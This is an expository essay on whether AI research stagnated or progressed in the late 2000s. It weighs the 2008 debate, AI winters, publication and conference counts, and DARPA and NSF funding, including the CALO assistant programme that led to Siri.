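# Evidence on whether AI research was stagnating or progressing in the late 2000s

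## The dispute in 2008 and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, recognising objects and solving problems. Researchers usually date the field to a summer meeting in 1956. By the late 2000s (roughly 2005 to 2011), the field was about fifty years old, and people who knew its history well disagreed about whether it had made steady progress or hardly any.

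In January 2008 the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. In *AI?*, Roger Schank (2008), an emeritus professor at Northwestern University and a veteran of the field, recalled telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. He no longer believed it, partly because "we are barely closer to creating smart machines". Four months later the New York Times, in *Pursuing the Next Level of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), reported that AI researchers were making progress after three decades of disappointments. The article profiled Daphne Koller, a Stanford researcher who had just won a prize for her work on reasoning with probabilities, and its evidence was a short list of things that worked: spam filters, traffic maps and driverless cars.

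These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both treat the preceding decades as disappointing. Everything on the newspaper's list is a special-purpose system, a program built for one task, which Schank still expected the field to produce. He could have accepted the whole list and kept his conclusion, because he was thinking about how far the field was from human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

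James Gaskin gave both verdicts in one article for the trade paper Network World that June, which Computerworld reprinted as *Artificial intelligence promised us great technology. But has it delivered?* For Gaskin, the answer depended on the definition. He considered AI "a huge disappointment" if it meant self-aware machines that learn and move about, but in daily use if it included web search, film recommendations and telephone voice recognition. The definition does settle part of the dispute, but two people can agree that human-level AI is the goal and still disagree about whether voice recognition was a step towards it. In a Slashdot discussion of the article, *Whatever Happened To AI?* (2008), one reader compared "true AI" to the horizon, which gets no closer however much ground you cover.

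### The early promises and the two winters

AI research had a stated goal from the start. The proposal for the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, quoted in Michael Swaine's *AI: It's OK Again!* (2007), was to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four organisers expected one summer's work to produce a significant advance on at least one of these. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation. Much of the scepticism in 2008 came from comparing the field with these forecasts, but a field can progress quite fast and still fall far short of a forecast.

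When promises like these fail, interest and money tend to drop, and researchers call such a period an AI winter. Popular histories count two and date the first from 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that opposed funding the more ambitious work on machine intelligence, and in the same year the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for research without a direct military use. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that a winter followed. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, he reports that the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership measures interest and not results, but this growth shows that the field can expand while a few famous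 laboratories lose funding.

Nobody disputes that the second winter happened. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. An engineer would interview a specialist such as a doctor, write down the rules the doctor seemed to use, run them on test cases and correct the errors. The best-known commercial example, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM. Few companies could afford that, and the market collapsed.

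Some researchers had warned of this. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the start-ups fail, governments withdraw their support and everybody hurriedly renames their projects. Some were already calling this prospect the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Schank wrote in *Where's the AI?* (1991) that he had run a panel with much the same warning in 1982.

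It is less clear when the second winter ended. Haigh describes a slump of two decades. He points out that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010, and that by 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English texts less than a third as often as at its peak. By that dating, the 2008 dispute took place during the winter. Yet the computer scientist James Hendler published *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), which implies that the last one already seemed to be over. Neither of Haigh's two signs is a good measure of the state of AI in 2008. Prizes come long after the work, and when Judea Pearl won the award in 2011, it was for research that dated largely from the 1980s. Many researchers had also stopped using the phrase "artificial intelligence", which would itself have made it rarer.

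### A new method and a name to avoid

Most AI of the boom years was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules that people write. Two sentences that language researchers liked to quote, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", show why this approach was difficult. To tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, a program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. In symbolic AI, someone has to enter that fact and an enormous number of others like it.

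From the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek took a statistical approach to speech recognition, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, a third column in Communications of the ACM, their program estimated from a large body of text how likely one word is to follow another, and used those estimates to guess the speaker's words. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammars in mainstream language research.

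Pearl brought probability into reasoning as well. His networks link beliefs to observations and revise each belief by Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose that 40% of all mail is spam, and that a certain word appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of other mail. The probability that a message containing the word is spam is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.003), or about 93%. The program gets its percentages by counting, so nobody has to write a rule about the word. This was a change of outlook. Koller recalled that when she started in the 1980s "there was a sense that numbers didn't belong in A.I.", according to the full text of the 2008 profile, which the news agency Trend reprinted as *Pursuing the Next Level of Artificial Intelligence* (2008).

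Much of this work was not called AI, so anyone who judged AI in 2008 by that label left out a good part of what worked. IBM did not class Jelinek's speech project as AI. Prospect reported in 2002 that researchers had been dropping the term since the late 1980s in favour of the names of their specialities. In business, according to *AI By Any Other Name* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 2005), the best way to kill a product was "to hang an 'AI' name on ...". People who worked on neural networks mostly called their field machine learning. Neural networks are learning systems made of many simple connected units, and a program uses data to adjust the strengths of the connections. Haigh reports that when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few accepted.

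### The AI effect

Labels also shifted for a reason unrelated to funding or sales. People tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. On the *Adages and Coinages* page of his CV, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his own version to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Garson posted a list of such sayings to a linguistics mailing list, including several from 1983 onwards, one of them by Schank and a co-author.

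Schank gave the fullest explanation of the effect in his 1991 report. Programs that read printed characters or played chess counted as AI while nobody was sure how to make them work. Once they worked, the novelty wore off, and people also noticed that the programs were poor models of a human mind. The work of finishing them looked like ordinary software engineering, even to the programmers doing it.

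Optimists in 2008 used the AI effect to defend the field, arguing that it looked unproductive only because others took over its successes. George Luger of the University of New Mexico told Gaskin that "AI just went to work". The defence has some force, but it can't cover every case, because there are sound reasons for discounting some successes. Schank's own test was whether a method would "scale up". At Yale in 1974 he met a colleague whose program could tell which number from one to ten a person had spoken. The program did what his colleague said it did, but Schank reasoned that if it compared the sound with ten stored samples, recognising any word at all would take hundreds of thousands of samples, so the program was no step towards understanding speech.

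The problem with this test is that it relies on a forecast. Schank admitted in 1991 that a program that actually stored every English word and compared them had since become conceivable, and he described such judgments as "best guesses about promises for the future". Much of the disagreement in 2008 was about similar guesses as to which of the working methods would also work on harder problems, given more data and faster machines.

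### Five things people meant by progress

"Progress" itself had at least five meanings in these arguments, and people slid between them without saying so.

Progress could mean more research, with more people, papers and money. These measure effort, as does the growth in membership during the supposed first winter. Progress could also mean a better score on a fixed task. Researchers call such a task a benchmark when it comes with shared data and a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems and track scores from year to year.

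Progress could also mean a machine doing something no machine had done before, but such feats are vivid and easy to misjudge. In 1971 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU held a fluent typed conversation about a table of toy blocks, and textbooks reprinted the dialogue for decades. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even when the subject was its blocks.

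In 2008, Schank took progress to mean getting closer to human-level AI. This is the hardest of the five meanings to measure, because nobody had a full list of what was missing. The last meaning is sounder foundations, which include a better understanding of why methods work and some agreement on how to test them. In an earlier article for AI Magazine, Schank had complained that the field lacked a coherent method and clear goals, and that laboratories could not agree on which topics mattered. Pearl's networks were an advance by this standard, whether or not anyone sold a product based on them.

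The better-informed commentators gave different answers for different meanings of "progress", without contradicting themselves. Winograd told Swaine in 2007 that machine learning was having great success in areas from web search to molecular biology, and that the resulting systems "will not converge to human-like intelligence". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the field had crossed a threshold thanks to web data and cheap computing power, but that its systems were still a long way from the flexibility of a two-year-old child.

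An invented example shows how research can progress in one sense but not in others. Suppose a team tests its translation program every year on the same thousand sentences. It scores 20 out of 100 in the first test, and the score then rises by 10% a year, reaching 32 after five years and 52 after ten. Measured by the benchmark, this is excellent, steady progress. Now suppose that the whole gain comes from feeding the program more pairs of translated sentences, so that it can match longer and longer phrases. After ten years it still cannot answer a simple question about a text it has just translated. If human-level AI requires that ability, and matching phrases will never supply it, the program is no closer to human-level AI. It may also have achieved no new feat, and nobody may understand translation any better than before.

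A sceptic and an optimist could both accept those eleven scores, because their predictions differ only for later years. The sceptic expects the curve to flatten once the remaining errors are all of the fruit-fly kind, while the optimist expects that enough text will fix those too. The score also cannot exceed 100. At 10% a year it would reach that limit in the seventeenth year and could not measure any progress after that.

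A promising method can also score poorly. Suppose a second team tries a method that could in principle learn any language task from raw text, but on the computers of the day it scores 12 on the benchmark. That score is a step backwards, and the team may well have trouble publishing the work.

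## What counts of papers and conference submissions show

The number of papers published is one measure of progress in AI, but it depends on which papers are classified as AI. Many researchers in the field avoided that name, which makes their papers harder to classify.

### How to tell which papers are about AI

The simplest way to count AI papers is to search a database for certain phrases, but the total depends heavily on the phrases chosen. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) compares four searches of one database, Web of Science, for articles from January 2010 to May 2020. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone returned 13,310 articles. Another team's longer list of phrases returned 57,993, and Liu and colleagues' own search returned 337,174. A search from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations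 agency that deals with patents, returned 532,314, forty times the lowest total. Only about 4% of the articles that Liu and colleagues count as AI mention "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, even though the name had come back into fashion in that decade.

To build their list, they started from ten core phrases, including "machine learning" and "neural net", and tested 204 other candidates. They calculated each candidate's hit ratio, which is the share of articles containing it that also contain a core phrase. They added candidates with a ratio of 70% or more and rejected those with 30% or less. For each candidate in between, they read 25 abstracts before deciding.

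"Perceptron", the name of an early kind of neural network, scored 86%. "Hidden Markov model" scored 15% and stayed off the list, although speech recognition had relied on these statistical models for decades. A speech paper from 2008 could therefore be left out of the count unless it contained another phrase on the list or appeared in an AI journal. WIPO included hidden Markov models, along with "logistic regression" and "fuzzy logic", and those three phrases added 195,477 articles, most often from public health and medicine. Medical researchers routinely use logistic regression to identify patients at risk, and very few would call that AI.

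The hit ratios come from articles published since 2010, so the list fits the vocabulary of the 2010s. It includes "generative adversarial network", a technique that had not been invented in 2008, and leaves out "knowledge-based system" and "case-based reasoning", which were common phrases in symbolic AI. The list probably misses a larger share of older work than of newer work, which would make the growth look steeper than it was.

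The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, relies mainly on journal categories instead. Its *AI articles, by selected country* covers six countries from 2003 to 2022. A paper counts if it appeared in a journal or conference series classified as AI, and an algorithm sorts the papers in journals that cover many disciplines. This avoids the trouble with logistic regression, but a paper on a neural network for reading X-rays doesn't count if it appeared in a radiology journal. The centre also gives each country full credit for a paper with authors from several countries, so adding up the countries gives too high a total. The error grows over time because international collaboration has become more common. Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a digest for a US government commission, reports that the share of AI papers with authors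 from more than one country doubled in twenty years.

Elsevier, the publisher that owns the Scopus database, trained an AI program to separate AI papers from the rest. It used characteristic terms collected from research, teaching, patents and the news, as de Kleijn-Lloyd (2019) explained in *Artificial Intelligence*. This method doesn't require a definition of AI in advance, but which papers it counts as AI depends on how people used these terms in the late 2010s. Its mistakes are also hard to see from outside, whereas anyone can read a list of phrases and object to one such as "logistic regression".

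### What the databases show

Growth rates differ even among counts that use the same database, because there are so many ways to count. By de Kleijn-Lloyd's figures, AI research in Scopus grew by 5.3% a year between 1998 and 2017, or about 2.7-fold overall. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, from Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics, also uses Scopus and finds that output grew nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2019, or about 14% a year. The two extra boom years in the second period can't explain a gap this large. The AI Index warns that its 2021 figures come from an entirely new set of publications and do not match its earlier reports.

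AI's share of all papers is a better guide than the raw number, because science as a whole was growing too. According to the AI Index, AI made up 0.82% of peer-reviewed publications in 2000, 1.3% in 2011 and 3.8% in 2019. AI therefore grew faster than the rest of science in the 2000s, but about five-sixths of the rise in its share came after 2011. The share grew by roughly 4% a year up to 2011 and 14% a year afterwards. Quoting only the 2000 and 2019 figures, as people often do, makes growth in the late 2000s look much faster than it was.

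Another series in the same report shows the opposite pattern. In a database that Microsoft compiled, the number of AI conference papers rose fourfold between 2000 and 2019, but nearly all the growth came before 2010. The number grew about 14% a year from 2000 to 2010, then only 9% in total by 2019. The count seems to be a poor measure of discovery, because it barely grew in the decade when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over the field.

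AI research grew by less than 5% a year from 2008 to 2012 and by more than 12% a year from 2013 to 2017, according to Elsevier figures reported in Research Information's *China leads way as AI accelerates*. The earlier rate is below Elsevier's twenty-year average, so a sceptic could say that AI research slowed down in those years. The baseline growth rate for research in all subjects is also uncertain. The same article puts it at 0.8% a year for 2013 to 2017, while *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research* (Jayabalasingham and colleagues, 2019), also from Elsevier and based on Scopus, puts it at 2.3%.

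China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 18% in 2003–2007 to 26% in 2008–2012, then fell to 24%. According to Elsevier's digest, a glut of conferences somewhat inflated the 26% figure. Over the same two periods the US share fell from 20% to 15%. World output would have had to rise by a third for American output to stay level, but five years of growth at 5% a year bring only 28%. This is rough arithmetic on rounded shares, but it suggests that American researchers may have published hardly more in 2008–2012 than in the five years before. Most of the people who argued about AI's progress in the American press worked in the United States, where the field may not have been growing much.

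Liu and colleagues offer stronger evidence for the optimists, since growth in their count accelerated from the mid-to-late 2000s. However, they counted only journal articles, and conferences are unusually important in this field. According to Scopus figures in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), AI accounted for 3% of journal articles in 2018 but 9% of conference papers.

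WIPO (2019) counted more than 1.6 million scientific publications on AI since the 1950s and nearly 340,000 inventions. It found that publications began to boom around 2001, about twelve years before patent applications did. The ratio of papers to inventions fell from 8:1 in 2010 to 3:1 in 2016, which WIPO interprets as a shift from theory to commercial use. Its broad list of phrases inflates the number of papers, so the ratios are not very reliable, though the direction of change is probably right.

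In 2008 a sceptic could have argued from this record that seven years of booming publication had produced no boom in inventions, and an optimist could have argued that research normally comes well before products. The later patents support the optimist on this narrow point, and not only because of deep learning. Of the 20,195 machine-learning patent applications in 2016, 2,399 concerned deep learning and 6,506 concerned neural networks, so even if no application was in both groups, more than half concerned other methods.

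### Two conferences, two verdicts

Conference submissions avoid the problem of definition, because authors decide that their work belongs there. They also come before publication and include work that reviewers rejected. The two main general conferences on machine learning were NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), which by the late 2000s covered far more than neural networks, and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning).

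The website Paper Copilot, which compiles conference statistics, lists 822 submissions to NIPS in 2005, 1,022 in 2008, 1,219 in 2010 and 1,400 in 2011. The compound annual growth rate from 2005 to 2010 was 8.2%. The number of accepted papers did not always rise with submissions, because it depends largely on how many papers the organisers have room for. NIPS accepted about 150 papers nearly every year through the 1990s, and 207 in both 2002 and 2005, although submissions rose from 710 to 822 between those two years.

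ICML, meanwhile, received a steady 550 to 600 submissions a year until 2012, when it received about 890. The jump surprised the organisers, who had recruited enough reviewers for 700. It's not clear why one conference grew while the other didn't, since they drew on much the same community. Researchers can choose where to send a paper, so the number of submissions to a conference may depend on its deadline or location as much as on how much work the field is doing.

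| What the series counts | Years | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all papers (AI Index) | 2000–2011 | 0.82% to 1.3% | 4% |
| The same | 2011–2019 | 1.3% to 3.8% | 14% |
| AI conference papers in Microsoft's database (AI Index) | 2000–2010 | about 3.7 times | 14% |
| The same | 2010–2019 | 1.09 times | 1% |
| AI papers found by Elsevier's program (Research Information) | 2008–2012 | not given | under 5% |
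| The same | 2013–2017 | not given | over 12% |
| NIPS submissions (Paper Copilot) | 2005–2010 | 822 to 1,219 | 8% |
| ICML submissions | several years to 2011 | steady at 550–600 | about 0% |

The conclusion one could draw in 2011 depended on which count one used. ICML was at a standstill, NIPS showed solid growth, and conference papers as a whole were growing rapidly. None of these series shows a decline, so they are evidence against stagnation if the word means that people were giving up on the research.

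### What the papers were about

Totals don't show which ideas were gaining ground. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) addresses this by comparing the influence of symbolic AI with that of neural networks. It uses 65,522 publications with phrases such as "expert system" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 with phrases such as "artificial neural network" and "perceptron", and tracks the earlier works each group cited, year by year from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic work dominates from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural-network work is clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

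The chart is limited evidence that the field had already changed direction a decade before the 2008 dispute, and that sceptics who judged AI by expert systems were judging the wrong research. Cardon and colleagues collected their publications in February 2018, in the middle of the deep-learning boom. An obscure neural-network paper from 1998 gets credit for every citation it received in 2016, so the chart shows how important the work became, not necessarily how important it was when it was new. Their phrases also leave out most of the statistical methods that were popular in the 2000s, such as support vector machines, which find the best dividing line between two classes of examples.

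The 2012 ICML submission counts are free of this hindsight because authors named the main topic of their own papers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, was the most common topic, with 66 papers. Another 46 were on kernel methods, which include support vector machines, and 36 were on neural networks and deep learning combined, about 4% of the total. These counts suggest that neural networks were still a minority interest in machine learning at the end of the period.

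The sceptics cared less about the choice between symbolic and statistical methods than about whether anybody was still working towards a machine with human abilities. Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, checked this in the bibliography of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Of the 1,374 works listed, she set aside 378 that were not AI research or that she could not find, and sorted the other 996 by the kind of machine they described. Only 27 were about machines that think or behave like people: 22 modelled human reasoning, and five imitated human behaviour without modelling the reasoning behind it. Some works counted in more than one group, and 987 were about machines that aim for the correct or best answer, regardless of how a person would find it. Yet nine of the ten dictionaries and other general reference works that Sweeney checked defined AI as the imitation of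 people. She concluded that this mismatch "cripples the ability to measure progress in the field."

The figure of 27 in 996 is limited evidence about AI research in the late 2000s. The textbook came out in 1995, so it cannot describe research done in 2008, and its two authors chose all the references. More importantly, a machine can match what a person can do without working like a person. Sweeney counted Cyc, a huge collection of everyday facts written in logic since 1984, among the works aimed at ideal reasoning, because it doesn't model the human mind. But Cyc was meant to give programs the common sense they lacked, which makes it one of the more direct attempts at human-level AI at the time. Her survey shows that few researchers were copying people, but it doesn't measure how many hoped to match human abilities.

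### Effort and discovery

The sceptic's main objection to every series here is that paper counts measure how much work people do, not how much they find out. A field can publish more because it has more students, because universities reward publication, or because someone has started another conference. Counts also don't distinguish a discovery from a small variation on last year's method. The papers themselves don't help, because, as Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat remarked, abstracts always report advances. Rising effort may even be a bad sign. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) cites a worry that science in general now needs more work to get the same or poorer results. If that was true of AI in 2008, the number of papers could have risen while progress slowed.

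The objection has some support in the bibliographies that Sweeney compared. In a field that builds on its own results, textbooks written a few years apart should cite many of the same works. Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook had 533 references, and Russell and Norvig cited only 110 of them three years later. The books may have differed in scope, and new editions drop old papers. Still, an overlap of about a fifth suggests that AI researchers in the 1990s had not agreed on which results were important, and counting papers would not have shown this.

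Optimists reply that research effort has lasting effects even when most papers are forgettable, partly because methods spread to other fields. Hajkowicz and colleagues searched 137 million publications for 214 AI phrases and calculated AI's share of publications in each field. In computer science it rose from 12.4% in 2000 to 16.0% in 2010. Over the same period it rose from 0.4% to 1.3% in biochemistry and genetics, from 0.3% to 0.8% in medicine, and from 1.1% to 2.3% in neuroscience. Proportionally, AI's share grew much faster in these three fields than in computer science. The phrases are broad, so some of these papers will have used fairly ordinary statistics. But biologists probably would not have tripled their use of these methods if the methods weren't useful to them.

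A sceptic like Schank could accept all of this, because a tool that helps biologists is still a special-purpose system. The other half of the reply, that research trains people who can change methods, is harder to dismiss. A student who spends four years on support vector machines learns to prepare data, run a fair comparison and notice when a program has only memorised its examples, and these skills carry over to neural networks. When ICML's submissions jumped in 2012, the organisers still assembled 470 reviewers, about 15% of them students. Submissions to NIPS stayed near 1,400 from 2011 to 2013, then climbed to 9,467 by 2020, according to Paper Copilot. Many of the people who supervised and reviewed this later work must have trained in the quieter years before it.

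## What funders did and how they judged the field

Funding, like the number of papers published, measures effort. But funders also decide what is worth paying for, often with advice from experts, so their budgets are some evidence of what informed outsiders expected from AI. Other factors, such as wars, deficits and politics, also affect their decisions. The most important funder of American AI was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, which had supported the field since the 1960s.

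### The dispute of 2005

In April 2005 the New York Times reported that DARPA was cutting funding for open-ended research at universities in favour of secret work and projects that promised quick results. A congressional hearing followed in May. According to the hearing record, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (House Committee on Science, 2005), DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million in fiscal year 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the universities' share fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% of the total to 21%.

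Researchers complained that DARPA now reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months, a short interval for fundamental work, and that many grants could pay only students who were American citizens. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, told the Times that American leadership in computing owed more to long-term work than to "the deliverables".

DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, denied that the agency had turned away from basic research. He argued that it paid for solutions to military problems, not for academic disciplines, and that the critics never named the research going undone. He also pointed to the $75 million that universities had received through subcontracts in 2003, across all fields. The computer science figures leave out such money, as IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* also noted, so they understate what universities received.

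Little of this dispute was about AI. DARPA gave Congress a breakdown of the money that universities had lost. The largest loss was in supercomputing, where university funding fell from $67 million to $14 million as the work moved from research to construction. Universities also lost $16 million in information security, and about $11 million when Congress ended a counterterrorism programme over privacy concerns. Funding for "intelligent software", the item closest to AI, fell from about $28 million to $8 million. These losses total roughly $100 million, a fifth of it from intelligent software.

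University funding for intelligent software fell by 70%, which could look like the start of another AI winter. DARPA said that the research had matured and that the tools were going into military command systems, though the agency had an obvious interest in saying so. Many computer scientists replied that even if those projects had matured, plenty of basic research remained to be done in new areas. According to the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments, they took DARPA's whole list of reasons as a concession.

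At the same hearing, Tether said DARPA wanted its computer science to move toward "cognitive" computing, meaning machines that learn about their users. He cited Bill Gates's remark that a computer that could learn would be worth more than ten Microsofts. DARPA was then making a large and fairly speculative investment in AI, even though critics accused it of short-term thinking.

### A plan to double the money

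DARPA had no budget line called artificial intelligence. The closest was Cognitive Computing Systems, which the agency justified to Congress each February. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) promised "the next revolution in computing" and machines that would "literally be systems that know what they are doing". DARPA planned to double spending on these systems by 2011. The table compares that plan with the latest figures from DARPA's 2006, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2011 sheets.

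| Fiscal year | Plan in February 2005 ($ million) | Latest figure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 150 | 146 |
| 2006 | 201 | 159 |
| 2007 | 241 | 165 |
| 2008 | 263 | 175 (estimate) |
| 2009 | 274 | 123 |
| 2010 | 301 | 133 |
| 2011 | 309 | 90 (request) |

Over the seven years, the budget line received about $1 billion of the planned $1.7 billion. It doesn't cover everything DARPA spent on AI, since the agency paid for machine translation and its driverless-car contests under other headings. It also includes some things that few people would call AI, such as $2 million that Congress added in 2010 for research on producing bio-butanol, a fuel.

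Congress made the first cuts, taking $35 million from DARPA's cognitive computing line in 2006. That summer, the Computing Research Association's *Senate Appropriators Target Cognitive Computing, IT Research Again* (2006) reported that senators wanted to cut the line for a second year. The final bill for 2007 cut DARPA's request by $159 million, including $30 million of the $63 million requested for Integrated Cognitive Systems, according to the association's *Compromise Reached on FY 07 Defense Approps; Cognitive Computing Suffers Cut* (2006). The association objected that cognitive computing was one area where DARPA had responded well to its critics of 2005.

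DARPA's technical managers wanted to spend much more on AI, but the politicians wanted to spend less. The managers' view is probably better evidence of how the research looked to people who followed it closely, although they were defending their own programme.

DARPA later cut its own spending plans. In February 2007 it intended to spend $202 million on this budget line in 2009, but a year later it planned only $145 million. It explained that some of the technology was mature enough to move to another part of the budget for military trials. DARPA also toned down its description of the work. In 2006 it still wrote that these machines would "literally" know what they were doing. It dropped "literally" in 2007, and in 2008 it removed the whole sentence from its opening description of the budget line, along with a reference to "self-awareness". It looks as if expectations had come down, though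 possibly someone just tidied the text.

### CALO and Siri

The best-known project on this budget line was an office assistant. In July 2003 DARPA (2003) announced the first contracts in its PAL programme (later short for Personalized Assistant that Learns). Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for the first phase of a system to help managers with email, meetings, office space and quarterly reports. SRI International, a research institute in California, received $22 million for the first phase of CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). SRI had 20 subcontractors, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

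DARPA wanted CALO to be an office assistant that would learn from working with its user, take advice in plain language, explain itself and handle new situations that its programmers had not anticipated. It might, for example, book the cheapest flight for a business trip and then cancel the meetings that clashed with it. If the user approved of how it did such jobs, it would start doing them unprompted. No single technique was enough for this. MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) reported that by late 2007, 25 universities and companies were working on separate parts of CALO, drawing on machine learning, language processing and other areas of AI.

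DARPA tested the assistants every year to measure how well they had learned to do their job. Measuring learning was sensible because programmers can make an assistant look clever by writing in the answers beforehand. The researchers also had to use the software themselves. In 2008 DARPA reported that the assistant could now learn a user's topics of interest, priorities and role in an organisation, and use this knowledge to prepare briefings and sort email.

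These reports are weak evidence of how much the assistants improved, because the budget sheets list accomplishments without scores. The same is true of another programme, Integrated Learning. Its systems learned to plan military medical evacuations from watching an expert do it once, which would be impressive if the plans were good. DARPA then had the systems compete against human novices, but its account to Congress omits the result.

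SRI's history, *Artificial intelligence: CALO*, describes a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers. DARPA's figures for the assistant programme total about $226 million from 2005 to 2011, including Carnegie Mellon's work and the years after the main project ended. According to DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)*, the US Army built parts of the programme into its Command Post of the Future, which combines data from different feeds in a single display.

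The best-known result is Siri. SRI drew on the assistant research to create it and spun it out as a company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. For optimists, this is a good example of public funding for AI leading to a successful product, though it took eight years. But Siri was much narrower than the assistant DARPA had ordered. It handled spoken requests for a limited set of services, such as setting a reminder or checking the weather, and it was easily confused. A sceptic could fairly call it another special-purpose system or a collection of them.

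In 2008, an outsider would have seen an expensive programme with a shrinking budget and a list of demonstrations, and neither side could have cited Siri in an argument.

### Other public funders

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American university research, became more important as DARPA withdrew. In 2004 it supplied 86% of federal money for basic computer science at universities, according to the Computing Research Association's *Concerns about the Status of the Federal Effort in IT R&D* (2005). Yet its computing directorate approved 16% of competitive proposals that year, compared with 25% across the NSF.

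This low rate is weak evidence of what reviewers thought of the field, because the rate can fall without any change in their opinions. The directorate's funding had grown, but the number of proposals had more than doubled in five years, partly because DARPA had withdrawn, the leading departments had hired 27% more faculty, and scientists in other fields had started applying. The directorate had also chosen to give larger grants, which left money for fewer of them. These figures are for computing as a whole, and AI's success rate may have been higher or lower.

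A low success rate for grant proposals can affect which ideas researchers pursue. Staff of the House Committee on Science noted that NSF's expert review panels tend to be more conservative than DARPA, where a single manager can back a risky project. When five out of six proposals are rejected, an applicant with an unfashionable method has good reason to propose something safer.

Like DARPA, the European Union considered machines that perceive and learn worth a large programme, and it made cognitive systems and robotics one of the main themes of its information technology research from 2007. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a much smaller programme on neural computation in 2004, led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. That programme supported several of the people whose methods dominated the field after 2012.

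### Investors and the word "AI"

Private investors seem to have been warier than governments. The Economist quoted Alex Castro in June 2007 as saying that investors were put off by the term "voice recognition", which, like "artificial intelligence", they associated with systems that "have all too often failed to live up to their ...". A year earlier, the Pittsburgh Business Times had reported that some people in robotics believed the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of raising money.

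Researchers' habit of calling AI by other names also helped them to win grants. It is hard to tell how often this mattered, since rejected applicants rarely learn whether the term they used was the reason. Using the term "artificial intelligence" certainly did not rule out DARPA funding. SRI ran CALO from its Artificial Intelligence Center, and DARPA's 2003 announcement listed artificial intelligence first among the areas the programme would advance.

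The stigma is quite limited evidence about the state of research. It shows that investors remembered earlier failures, and such memories can last for years after the technology has improved. An investor who lost money on expert systems in 1988 could turn down a speech recognition company in 2007 without reading any recent research. The investors' decisions may also have been commercially sound, because a method can improve steadily and still be far from a profitable product.

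### When falling or rising budgets mislead

DARPA's spending on Cognitive Computing Systems fell from $133 million in 2010 to a requested $90 million in 2011, a drop of 32%. Most of this drop came from moving two programmes to a new budget line, Machine Intelligence, so it does not show that the research had stalled (DARPA, *RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2010). One programme was to build machines that read ordinary text and extract facts from it, and the other was to combine information from many sources. DARPA requested $38 million for the two of them in 2011. Adding this back brings the 2011 total to $128 million, 4% less than in 2010.

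DARPA's reasons for the new line are even harder to reconcile with stagnation. It wrote that AI had begun with rules and symbols, then turned to imitating human intelligence, but that recently "a more powerful approach has emerged", which added statistical methods and huge collections of data. DARPA was asking Congress for money, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but it was also saying this approach was better than the cognitive computing it had promoted for five years.

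Some of the earlier fall was unrelated to computing. In 2009 the budget line ended up with $22 million less than DARPA had planned, and DARPA reported that half of this came from moving money to developing an H1N1 swine flu vaccine.

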